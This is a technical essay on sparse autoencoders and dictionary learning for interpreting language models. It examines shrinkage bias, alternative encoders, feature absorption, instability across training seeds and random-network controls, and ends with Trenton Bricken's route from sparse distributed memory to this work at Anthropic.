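The L1 penalty makes active strengths too small. For one atom with a true strength of 1, the loss $\tfrac12(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is lowest at $f = 1 - \lambda$, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ even a perfect solver with no noise returns 0.9. Overlap between atoms can shrink the strengths further. In the example of three directions, ISTA with the same penalty converges to (0.8, 0.8, 0) when the true code is (1, 1, 0). Because $d_1$ and $d_2$ partly cancel, lowering both strengths reduces the L1 penalty a lot and increases the reconstruction error only a little.

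Statisticians and engineers knew about this bias long before sparse autoencoders, and "shrinkage" is part of ISTA's name. The standard remedy is to use the L1 code only to decide which atoms are active and then refit their strengths by least squares. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) applies the same reasoning to one-pass thresholding, where least squares can recover the strengths if the active set is right. Refitting would turn the half-strength readout (0.5, 0.5, 0) into (1, 1, 0), but it can't fix (2.5, 0, 0), where one active feature is missing.

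Interpretability researchers encountered the same problem in 2024, when Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey called it feature suppression. That year, Nanda and co-workers at Google DeepMind kept an autoencoder's dictionary but replaced its encoder with an optimiser that solved for each code separately. One of their solvers, gradient pursuit, was borrowed from signal processing, where Blumensath and Davies had published it in 2008.

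### TopK and JumpReLU

Two newer encoders replace soft thresholding with rules that don't shrink the values they keep. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU keeps every value above a threshold $\theta$. Both set the rest to zero. The table shows the results for the values 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3.

| Encoder | Result | Penalty or constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Soft threshold (shifted ReLU), $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 | L1 |
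| JumpReLU, $\theta = 0.45$ | 0.9, 0.5, 0 | L0, with $\lambda = 0.1$ |
| TopK, $k = 1$ | 0.9, 0, 0 | at most $k$ active features |

Zhu and colleagues derive all three rules from one ISTA-like step by requiring strengths to be nonnegative and applying the penalty or constraint in the last column. JumpReLU comes from the L0 penalty. Keeping a value $u$ adds $\lambda$ to the objective, while setting it to zero adds $u^2/2$ through the squared-error term. Keeping it therefore gives a lower total when $u$ is above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$, which is about 0.45 for $\lambda = 0.1$.

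Neither rule adds explaining away. For the code (1, 1, 0), TopK with $k = 2$ still returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), because the overlap between the directions, not a penalty, shrinks the values.

O'Neill and his co-authors report that Leo Gao and co-workers at OpenAI, citing Makhzani and Frey, proposed k-sparse autoencoders for language models in 2024. TopK was therefore borrowed from machine learning. Gao's team wanted to simplify tuning and improve the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and they trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. Gabriel Goh, one of Gao's co-authors, had co-written the 2020 essay on superposition. Bricken and colleagues had mentioned Makhzani and Frey's method in 2023, but as a way to make a network's own units more separate, not as an encoder for dictionary learning.

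JumpReLU is hard thresholding with negative values removed, but its name comes from a 2019 paper by Benjamin Erichson and co-workers on defending image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and co-workers brought JumpReLU to sparse autoencoders in 2024. The function may therefore have reached interpretability through machine learning, even though researchers in signal processing used it first.

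All the encoders in the table also rule out negative strengths. *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding* (2016) shows that this doesn't limit what a dictionary can represent if it also contains the opposite of each atom. The dictionary must then be larger, because one axis such as male–female needs two features. Zhu and his co-authors consider this a serious defect. Their encoder keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign, and they report better reconstruction than TopK and JumpReLU across four language models.

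### Features that stop responding

Training can leave some features permanently inactive. If a feature's encoder row gives a negative value on every input, the ReLU outputs zero, and the reconstruction loss provides no gradient to change either the row or the atom. Iterative solvers compare the atom itself with the data, so an inactive atom can become active again whenever it fits the data. When O'Neill and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on the language model GPT-2, the sparse autoencoder ended with 11% of its features unused, and the iterative solver with none.

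The resampling procedure of Bricken and colleagues resembles K-SVD's rule for replacing unused atoms. At four points in training, they checked for features that had been silent for the previous 12,500 steps. For each silent feature, they replaced its direction with that of a data vector drawn at random, favouring inputs with a high loss, whereas K-SVD takes the worst-represented vector. They also reset the feature's encoder row to the new direction, at a fifth of the average length of the active rows, so that the feature would respond only weakly at first. K-SVD computes its codes from the dictionary and has no encoder to reset, so this step is specific to autoencoders, even if the idea of replacing atoms came from K-SVD.

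### Can a solver be too strong?

Bricken and colleagues used an autoencoder, whose encoder performs one step of ISTA, instead of a better solver partly because autoencoders scale. They also mention that the standard dictionary-learning methods they tried had "significant issues with overfitting", and they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong".

1. The aim is to find the features that the network uses, and not every pattern in its activations.
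2. A network can use a feature only if its later layers can read it. These layers can't solve compressed sensing exactly, because that problem is NP-hard.
3. An iterative method may recover features that the later layers can't read.
4. A sparse autoencoder's encoder closely resembles a layer of a language model, so it should recover about as much as such a layer could.

The aim is reasonable, but the point about NP-hardness is weaker than it seems, because ISTA and matching pursuit don't solve the NP-hard problem either. Each round of ISTA is a matrix multiplication and a threshold, so a network with several layers left could in principle run several rounds, if it had enough neurons to hold the intermediate results. The argument is strongest for the network that Bricken and colleagues studied, where the activations pass through little more than a linear map before the output.

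*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives figures suggesting that iterative methods can recover more features than one-pass encoders. In the earlier example of a million features with 100 active, a purely linear readout needs about 20,000 dimensions, while non-linear recovery needs about 920. A typical hidden layer has 4,096. Both figures leave out unknown constants, and an encoder with a ReLU isn't purely linear, so they don't show how many features a real network stores that its own later layers can't read. Training is also unlikely to make a network store features that none of its later layers can read.

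The weakest premise is that a simple encoder will find roughly the features that the network can use. Bricken and co-workers write that the single-token features from their shuffled network fit the hypothesis that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset instead of the network's own representations. A weak encoder can therefore find features that the network doesn't use. The encoder is also much wider than a layer of the network and is trained to reconstruct activations rather than predict text.

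### Stronger encoders in practice

O'Neill and his co-authors first tested stronger encoders on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in eight dimensions. When the methods were given the true dictionary, an iterative solver that started from the autoencoder's codes matched the true features best. When they had to learn the dictionary too, the average correlation with the true codes was more than 10% higher for sparse coding than for the autoencoder.

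They then trained three models, each with 16,896 features, on activations from GPT-2. One was a standard sparse autoencoder, another had an extra hidden layer in the encoder, and the third used 100 steps of iterative optimisation for each batch. GPT-4o wrote explanations of 500 features from each model, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which examples would activate the feature.

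| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Average active features | Median F1 of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver | 0.070 | about 19, ignoring tiny values | about 0.6 |

O'Neill and his co-authors conclude that these results refute the assumption that interpretable features require a simple encoder. That seems right for this kind of score, at least for the encoder with the extra layer. The iterative solver did no better than the autoencoder, which they attribute to poor training. But the score doesn't settle the worry that a strong solver might find features the network can't access, because GPT-4o can easily describe a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use. The score also comes from the strongest activations, where features tend to look most consistent.

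Their other objection is that a simple encoder is too restrictive because language models build their activations through many rounds of computation. This doesn't quite answer the argument either, because the amount of computation that went into producing a feature doesn't determine how much computation a later layer needs to read it.

Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute several known defects to amortisation, including unused features, feature splitting and feature absorption. In absorption, a general feature fails to respond on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over. They report that the defects became significantly milder when they reduced or removed amortisation. If they are right, some of what a simple encoder finds reflects the encoder's limits, which is further evidence against treating its features as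 a guide to what the network can read.

### Matching pursuit as an encoder

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Valérie Costa and her co-authors replace the one-pass encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit rounds and train the dictionary through them. Each round applies a linear operation to the residual, but the residual depends on the atoms chosen in earlier rounds. The code can therefore contain features that no single linear map could extract from $x$.

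They first tested the method on 20 artificial features, 11 general ones and 9 specific ones that belonged to three of the general features. Features at different levels were perpendicular, while those at the same level could overlap. A ReLU autoencoder and a TopK variant merged specific features with the general features they belonged to. An autoencoder designed for hierarchies kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between features on the same level. The matching pursuit version recovered both kinds of structure at low and moderate overlap, but it also degraded at high overlap.

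On four vision models, the matching pursuit autoencoder explained more of the variance than the other autoencoders at a similar number of active features. Its reconstruction error kept falling with extra rounds, even beyond the number used in training, whereas a TopK autoencoder could get worse when $k$ differed from its training value. In CLIP, a model of images and captions, the standard autoencoders mostly learned separate features for images and for captions, while matching pursuit found many that responded to both.

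These results support the premise that an iterative method can find features a single layer can't extract. Costa and her co-authors take them as evidence that useful features needn't be linearly accessible. But their vision experiments used the final layer of each network, after which little computation remains that could use such features. The results therefore don't show that the networks themselves use the features matching pursuit found, and the worry that they don't is harder to dismiss.

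### Better codes from a bad dictionary

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* provides the most direct test of encoder against dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues created artificial activations from known features and withheld certain combinations from training. They then tested whether a classifier could read one feature from the codes of the withheld combinations. An iterative solver is less vulnerable to this change than a trained encoder because it solves a separate optimization problem for each vector.

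With the true dictionary, FISTA gave about 97% accuracy on the new combinations at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. When FISTA also had to learn the dictionary, it reached 92% for up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a classifier on the raw activations, but its correlation with the true features fell to about 0.3 at 10,000. At 100 features, more training data helped FISTA considerably but did not help the autoencoders.

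They then kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with FISTA. Recovery hardly improved, because the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions. This is compatible with O'Neill's finding that a better solver helps, since his solver's advantage was clearest when it had the true dictionary. The encoder may still be partly at fault, because an autoencoder learns its atoms from the codes its encoder produces. With 5,000 features, the iterative method's learned atoms had an average cosine of only about 0.25 with the true ones. The method was too weak at that size, which makes the original worry that it is too strong less important in practice.

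On real language models, the differences were small. For Pythia-70M, a classifier identified categories of text with 92.38% accuracy from the iterative method's codes and 92.21% from either the autoencoder's codes or the raw activations. For Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features, average accuracy over eight datasets was 95.79% for the iterative method, 94.63% for a TopK autoencoder and 95.62% for the raw activations. Higher accuracy shows that a code preserves more information about the text, but the network may not use that information. Removing individual features and measuring the effect on the network's output, as Bricken and co-workers did, would test whether it does. This test would work equally well for features from an iterative solver.

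## Whether the recovery guarantees apply to language models

Removing a feature and measuring the effect on the output shows whether a network relies on that one direction. Interpretability researchers have often hoped for more, namely that a sparse autoencoder can find all the real features of a language model. That conclusion needs six premises:

1. Every activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions.
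2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. The directions differ enough from one another to tell apart.
4. The dictionary has the right number of atoms.
5. Training finds the best dictionary instead of getting stuck at a worse one.
6. The model uses the directions that the autoencoder finds.

Recovery theorems can at best guarantee that the learned atoms match the directions that make up the activations. Determining whether later layers use those directions requires separate evidence.

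### The case for recovery

Klindt and colleagues make the strongest case for recovery. They start with the variables behind an image, such as whether it contains an elephant. Some process turns these variables into pixels, and a network turns the pixels into activations. Both mappings are highly non-linear, but a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and co-workers shows that the two combined are linear under certain conditions, including that the network classifies data of a certain clustered kind and has reached the lowest possible loss. To illustrate this, Klindt and colleagues added the activation vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball. The sum was close to the vector for a picture of both. Over ten such examples, the sums of activations matched significantly better than a baseline, but the sums of raw pixels did not.

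If the activations are a linear mixture of sparse variables, compressed sensing gives the number of dimensions needed to separate them. Klindt and colleagues compare published autoencoders with that bound, leaving out its unknown constant. If 300 of the 33.6 million features in the largest dictionary of *Scaling Monosemanticity* are active at once, the bound is 300 × ln(33.6 million/300), or about 3,490 dimensions. Claude 3 Sonnet's width isn't public, but they use 4,096 for the comparison, so recovery looks just about possible.

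However, the bound leaves too thin a margin to ignore its missing constant. Donoho and Tanner's formula for a typical sparse vector gives about 5,260 dimensions for the same numbers, and 4,096 dimensions would be enough for only about 227 active features. The formula assumes random directions, so neither figure establishes whether recovery would work in a trained network.

Nobody has a list of the true variables, so Klindt and colleagues use interpretability as a proxy for recovery. They assume that people find a true feature easier to understand than a mixture of features. If so, a high interpretability score is evidence that a dictionary has separated the features. A 2012 study they cite replaced ordinary word vectors with non-negative sparse codes, which raised precision on an interpretability test from 46% to 92%. A later version of the paper, *A unifying framework from neural superposition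 to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), keeps the same structure of identifiability theory, compressed sensing and interpretability scores.

The theorem about linearity and the recovery guarantees of compressed sensing rest on different assumptions. The theorem assumes as many neurons as variables, while in superposition the variables outnumber the neurons. Theorems of this type also often assume dense variables, whereas compressed sensing needs sparse ones. The 2025 paper acknowledges both gaps. It also points out that a plain sum doesn't record which properties belong together, because "a blue triangle and a red square" and "a blue square and a red triangle" have the same four features. A network that can tell these apart must represent something besides the sum of those features.

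### Features that aren't single directions

In 2024 Joshua Engels and co-workers found a group of autoencoder features in GPT-2 whose activity traces a circle for the days of the week. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) report similar shapes in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures and colours. They use "manifold" to mean a smooth curved shape with few dimensions. When they gradually moved activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly, so the shapes are unlikely to be only an artefact of plotting. Their test sentences varied one concept at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what share of a model's features are curved.

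A circle still fits the shared equation, but the choice of atoms is ambiguous. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle. Strengths can't be negative in a standard sparse autoencoder, so it could use four atoms, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes. These atoms reconstruct every day exactly, with at most two active at a time. The reconstruction stays exact if the axes are rotated by any angle, so many different dictionaries fit equally well.

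With a larger dictionary, the autoencoder could instead give each day its own atom, an arrangement Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The sparsity penalty favours these seven atoms over the four-atom solution, because a day 51 degrees from an axis has an L1 of about 1.41 with four atoms and 1 with its own atom. Inspecting any one of the seven would not reveal that the days form a cycle.

They also prove a recovery theorem for curved features. If $k$ atoms span the $k$-dimensional space that contains a feature, an idealised decoder can recover that space when the coherence is below $1/(2k-1)$. This is the coherence guarantee from compressed sensing, rearranged. For a circle, $k$ is 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3. But a standard autoencoder gives atoms only non-negative strengths, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them. Covering a whole circle around the origin takes at least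 three atoms, and any three directions in a plane have a coherence of at least 0.5, so a standard autoencoder that covers the circle can't meet the condition.

An autoencoder with 512 atoms, trained on artificial data with known curved features in 128 dimensions, recovered the shapes most compactly when about four atoms could be active at once. Unrelated shapes shared atoms when the limit was lower, and many redundant atoms responded to each point when it was higher. In language models, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of compact groups and tiling.

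The evidence counts against treating each atom as a complete feature, but the researchers don't conclude that autoencoders are useless. An autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads one shape over many atoms. On the artificial data, the researchers could regroup the atoms afterwards by studying which ones were active together.

### Features that depend on one another

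The premise that few features are active at once is hard to test with a sparse autoencoder, because training forces its codes to be sparse. The autoencoders in *Scaling Monosemanticity* left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, and that remainder could contain more sparse features or something that isn't sparse.

The method can fail even on very sparse features if they always occur together. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example of feature absorption, which David Chanin and co-workers reported in 2024. In this example, a feature for words starting with L may fail to respond to "lion" when the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

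Suppose the directions for "starts with L" and "lion" are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength one when active. The word "lion" starts with L, so its activation vector is the sum of the two directions.

| Dictionary | Atoms active for "lion" | L1 for "lion" | Atoms active for other L words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "starts with L" and "lion" | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| "starts with L" and one atom along their sum | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

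Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, but the second has sparser codes. The second is also wrong, because its general feature does not activate on a word that starts with L.

Tang and colleagues explain absorption by showing that hierarchies of concepts create points where training can get stuck. Sun and colleagues attribute it to the one-pass encoder, as described in the previous section. Both may contribute, but in this example the absorbed dictionary is the best one under the sparsity penalty, so a perfect optimiser with an exact solver would still produce it.

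### Directions that crowd together

The coherence-based guarantee is too weak to be useful at the scale of a language model. To guarantee recovery of 300 active features, it requires a coherence below 1/599, or about 0.0017. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and many more features than dimensions, the coherence can't fall below about 0.016, so the guarantee covers at most 32 active features.

Restricted isometry allows many more active features, but it fails if even two directions nearly coincide. If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, each of the two overlap terms in Candes and Tao's condition is at least 0.9, and their sum must be below 1. Feature splitting produces many groups of similar directions in the autoencoder's dictionary. If the network itself stores related features in tight clusters, as Bricken and colleagues suggested, the condition fails for the network's real directions.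 If the clusters are instead a by-product of the sparsity penalty, the autoencoder isn't recovering the real directions.

Recovery may still be possible where the guarantees don't apply. Candes and Tao's experiments succeeded far beyond the range their condition covered, but they used random matrices, which almost never contain clusters of nearly parallel directions.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

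Researchers know how many features there are in artificial data because they planted them, but in a language model they have to choose how many to look for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether any choice is the right one. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further.

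"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" describes eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Its experiments move features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which it calls stitching. Some features had no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, meaning no feature there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with them. Adding one of these usually lowered the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

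When Leask and colleagues added features from the larger autoencoder that had close counterparts in the smaller one, the error usually rose because the smaller dictionary then represented the same information twice. Replacing the counterparts with these features fixed this. Some of these features resembled several in the smaller dictionary, which suggested that the larger autoencoder had combined them.

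The sparsity penalty encourages atoms that combine concepts, since one atom for "blue square" gives a sparser code than separate atoms for "blue" and "square". To look for such atoms, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the atoms of the first. It described each of 49,152 atoms as a mixture of about four out of 2,304 more basic ones. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the matching atom from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

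The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. The quiz was also fairly easy, because the four wrong options were random. The stitching results are stronger evidence, because they rest on reconstruction error rather than a language model's descriptions. Together, these results make it unlikely that enlarging a dictionary will produce a complete set of basic features. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no dictionaries as large as those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

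### Different starting weights, different features

If training reliably found one correct dictionary, it would find the same one from any random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 features, on activations from one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the seed, which determines the starting weights.

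They paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, once by encoder rows and once by atoms, each time choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of an average autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight.

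Many of the unshared features were interpretable, though features shared by more seeds scored higher on average. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its nearest match in the other autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Any single run is therefore likely to miss some features that researchers would find useful.

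Earlier work had been more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that training was robust across two seeds for several layers and sparsity penalties. Paulo and Belrose point out that the earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty. In their own experiments, they also found more overlap between seeds with L1 than with TopK.

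In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if a close match appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if a match appeared in at most 5%. The table shows the results for 16,384 features.

| Autoencoder | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
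|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

For the TopK autoencoders with 64 active features, the average feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Paulo and Belrose's corresponding figure is 42%, although the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. More training didn't remove the instability, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

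The L1 autoencoders are the most stable across seeds, but stable features can still be wrong. In the "lion" example, every seed could settle on the same wrong atom because the sparsity penalty favours it. Disagreement between seeds proves that at least one dictionary is incomplete or wrong, but dictionaries can also agree because they share a bias.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to roughly make up for their lower activity. Unstable features more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. So most of what these autoencoders capture is reproducible, even if a sizeable minority of their features are not.

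Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but as a group they occupied nearly the same lower-dimensional region of activation space every time. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues planted 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly across seeds, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with the rotating axes in the days-of-the-week example, many different sets of atoms can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

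The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss, which has many local optima, while Klindt and colleagues suspect weak encoders and optimisation. Better training or stronger solvers would help if either explanation is right. If the features are planes or curves, no solver can find the correct atoms because none exist, and researchers should compare whole subspaces instead.

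Gerasimov and colleagues offer a fix that works under any of these explanations. They pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and briefly retrained the result. The new dictionary was more stable than a standard one and explained nearly as much variance. The method requires training several autoencoders, and it discards features that few runs find, whether or not they are real.

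### How training gets stuck

Tang and colleagues give a small example of training that stops at a bad solution. An autoencoder with two hidden units has to reconstruct two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One unit activates for both features and reconstructs each as (0.5, 0.5), while the other never activates. The squared error is 0.5 for each feature, but as long as the second unit stays inactive, changing only the encoder or only the decoder can't reduce it.

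Making the active unit respond to only one feature would leave the total error at 1, because the unit would rebuild that feature perfectly and miss the other completely. Lowering the error requires activating the silent unit, which resampling does. This gives a theoretical explanation for a technique that Bricken and colleagues found by experiment.

The general theory is less secure for language models. It replaces the true loss with a simpler one that treats features one at a time, which requires each of $n$ features to be active with probability at most $1/n$. This means at most one feature is active on average, while large autoencoders use hundreds per token. At exactly $1/n$, the bound on the approximation error is as large as the worst possible reconstruction error, so the bound is informative only when features are rarer. The examples show that bad solutions exist, but the theorems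 don't show how often training on real activations reaches one.

Tang and colleagues propose fixing some of the learned features to directions that researchers already know, and they report much better recovery. The older theory would predict this improvement, because knowing some directions makes the problem less like dictionary learning and more like compressed sensing. However, researchers must first find those features by another method.

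### Features of a random network

An autoencoder could pass all the tests described so far and still describe the text instead of what the model has learned about it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

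For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features and then used each description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. In smaller models, however, features from trained networks scored higher, which fits the result of Bricken and colleagues for a one-layer network.

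A random network can have interpretable features because the network still gives each token a consistent vector, and text is sparse, since any particular word is usually absent. Random layers may preserve that structure. Heap and colleagues also suggest that random layers could add sparse structure, but they do not determine which explanation is right.

In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties, whereas features in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few tokens. The scores did not reflect this difference because a description such as "responds to the word *lion*" is easy to verify.

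This weakens the case for using interpretability as a proxy for recovery. Klindt and colleagues could reply that their framework defines features as variables underlying the data, and that a random network may well preserve some of them. On that reading, the autoencoder has recovered real features, but they are features of the text, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence about what the model computes.

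Stability across seeds is better than automatic description scores at distinguishing a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although the automatic descriptions could still score highly. A researcher who reports both measures would at least catch this failure of the description scores.

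### Weak results on practical tasks

If autoencoders recovered the features a model uses, those features should help with practical tasks, such as detecting a property of a text or changing the model's behaviour. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues and a Google DeepMind team both reported weak results on such tasks. Experiments on Gemma-2-2B by Barin-Pacela and colleagues fit this pattern, since classifiers did slightly better with the raw activations than with the codes of a TopK autoencoder.

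With labelled examples, a classifier can find a useful direction in the raw activations by itself, so a dictionary has little to add. A poor result for a classifier trained on dictionary features therefore doesn't disprove recovery. A dictionary should help most when nobody knows what to look for, and accuracy on labelled data doesn't measure that.

Replacing a model's activations with the rebuilt versions is a more direct test, but an incomplete dictionary can still score well on it. In the GPT-2 experiments of Leask and colleagues, the largest dictionary preserved 98% of the layer's contribution to prediction, measured against a baseline of setting the activations to zero. The smallest preserved 91.5%, although it had only 768 features for 768 dimensions, and so wasn't overcomplete, and it missed many of the features that larger dictionaries found.

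Changing one feature at a time can also give misleading results. Bhalla and colleagues argue that if an atom covers only a small part of a curve, strengthening it pushes the activation vector off the curve instead of along it. This could explain why steering a model with single features is often unreliable. If they are right, moving along a whole group of atoms should work better. Their smooth path from Wednesday to Thursday supports this, but they built it from each day's average activations, not from autoencoder features.

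### What the older theory had predicted

Dictionary-learning theory had already identified the conditions behind many of these failures. The uniqueness theorems require every combination of atoms to occur, but "lion" never occurs without "starts with L". They also require the examples of each combination to vary enough to span all its dimensions. If every blue square has the same strength of "blue" and of "square", all blue squares are the same vector, which isn't enough to separate the two. Engineers also knew that their algorithms might miss the best dictionary, so different seeds could produce different dictionaries. Still, Paulo and Belrose write that one might have expected more overlap than they found.

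Research on curved features has precedents too. Bhalla and colleagues relate their theorem to sparse subspace clustering, a method from around 2013 that groups data points by the subspace they lie in instead of looking for single directions. Klindt and colleagues cite work from 2009 that extends compressed sensing to smooth curved surfaces. The idea of tiling comes from neuroscience, where it describes neurons that each respond to part of a range and together cover all of it.

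The idea that no dictionary size is correct is harder to find in the older work. Engineers chose a size that gave good reconstructions with an acceptable amount of computation, and theorists assumed that a true dictionary existed. If features keep splitting as the dictionary grows, that is more a reason to doubt this assumption than a failure to meet a condition of the recovery theorems.

Whether a network uses a feature is a question that didn't arise in sparse coding of images, because a photograph doesn't compute anything with its edges. The nearest precedent for the random-network control is Olshausen and Field's test on artificial images, which showed that whether their algorithm produced edges depended on the data. For a language model, researchers must also separate the structure that training created from the structure that was already in the text.

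## How the researchers' training shaped the framing

Dictionary-learning theory had predicted several of the failures of sparse autoencoders, but only researchers who knew the theory could use those predictions. Some of the researchers who applied dictionary learning to language models had worked with the founders of sparse coding. Others came from medicine or had no degree. If training shaped their ideas, people with different backgrounds should have asked different questions about the same activation vectors.

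### Bricken and sparse distributed memory

Trenton Bricken's career is the best evidence that the researchers' training shaped the framing. He entered a doctoral programme at Harvard to apply machine learning to protein design, but drifted into computational neuroscience. His first paper in that field, written with Cengiz Pehlevan in 2021, was about sparse distributed memory, a model of human memory that Pentti Kanerva published in 1988.

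In its simplest version, the model stores patterns, which are long strings of +1s and −1s. Each neuron has a fixed address, which is a string of the same length. To store a pattern, the model adds it to the contents of every neuron whose address differs from the pattern in at most $d$ places, so each neuron holds the sum of the patterns written to it. To recall a pattern from a noisy version, called the query, the model adds up the contents of all the neurons whose addresses differ from the query in at most $d$ places. The total therefore includes each stored pattern once for every neuron that is within distance $d$ of both the pattern and the query.

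Suppose the query shares eight neurons with pattern A and two with pattern B. Dividing the total by ten gives 0.8A + 0.2B. Each entry has the same sign as A, even where the two patterns disagree, so rounding each entry to +1 or −1 recovers A exactly.

The number of shared neurons falls roughly exponentially as the query and the pattern get further apart. Bricken and Pehlevan used this to connect the model to attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier positions in a text. Attention gives item $i$ the weight

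$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_j}}$$

where $q$ is the query, $k_i$ is the vector against which attention compares it, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the closest match dominates. For strings of +1 and −1, each extra disagreement lowers the dot product by the same amount, so an exponential decline with distance produces nearly the same weights. The approximation holds only under certain conditions, and they report that trained GPT-2 models meet them.

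Each neuron in Kanerva's model stores a mixture of unrelated patterns, and reading many neurons together reduces the interference between patterns. Bricken had therefore worked with something like superposition before he joined an interpretability team. But each pattern uses only the few neurons near it, so the neurons themselves form the sparse code, as in Olshausen and Field's model but not in the superposition hypothesis. Bricken's next two projects were also about sparsely active neurons. One used them to help a network learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, and the other was the study in which noise made networks sparse.

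### From Berkeley to Anthropic

According to a CV that Bricken posted in 2023, he visited the Redwood Center in Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023 and worked with Olshausen, Kanerva and Fritz Sommer. Sommer had co-written one of the uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries. Bricken then joined Anthropic, where the CV gives his job as "disentangling superposition using sparse coding".

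This CV lists a paper from May 2023 as still in press and doesn't mention *Towards Monosemanticity*, which came out later that year. Bricken was therefore already calling the work sparse coding before he and his colleagues published it. In his 2025 thesis, Bricken says that their way of decoding superposition "builds directly on" sparse coding research. The CV makes it unlikely that he saw this connection only in hindsight.

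*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed finding features with an overcomplete dictionary in September 2022, the month Bricken arrived in Berkeley, so his training there doesn't show that he brought the method to Anthropic. In a 2024 interview, the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, he recalls meeting Tristan Hume, who co-wrote the paper, by chance at a conference. Anthropic was then working on an activation function meant to make only a few neurons in a layer fire strongly, which was close to the research that got Bricken noticed. The team later moved from sparse neurons to dictionary learning, which matched his work with Olshausen.

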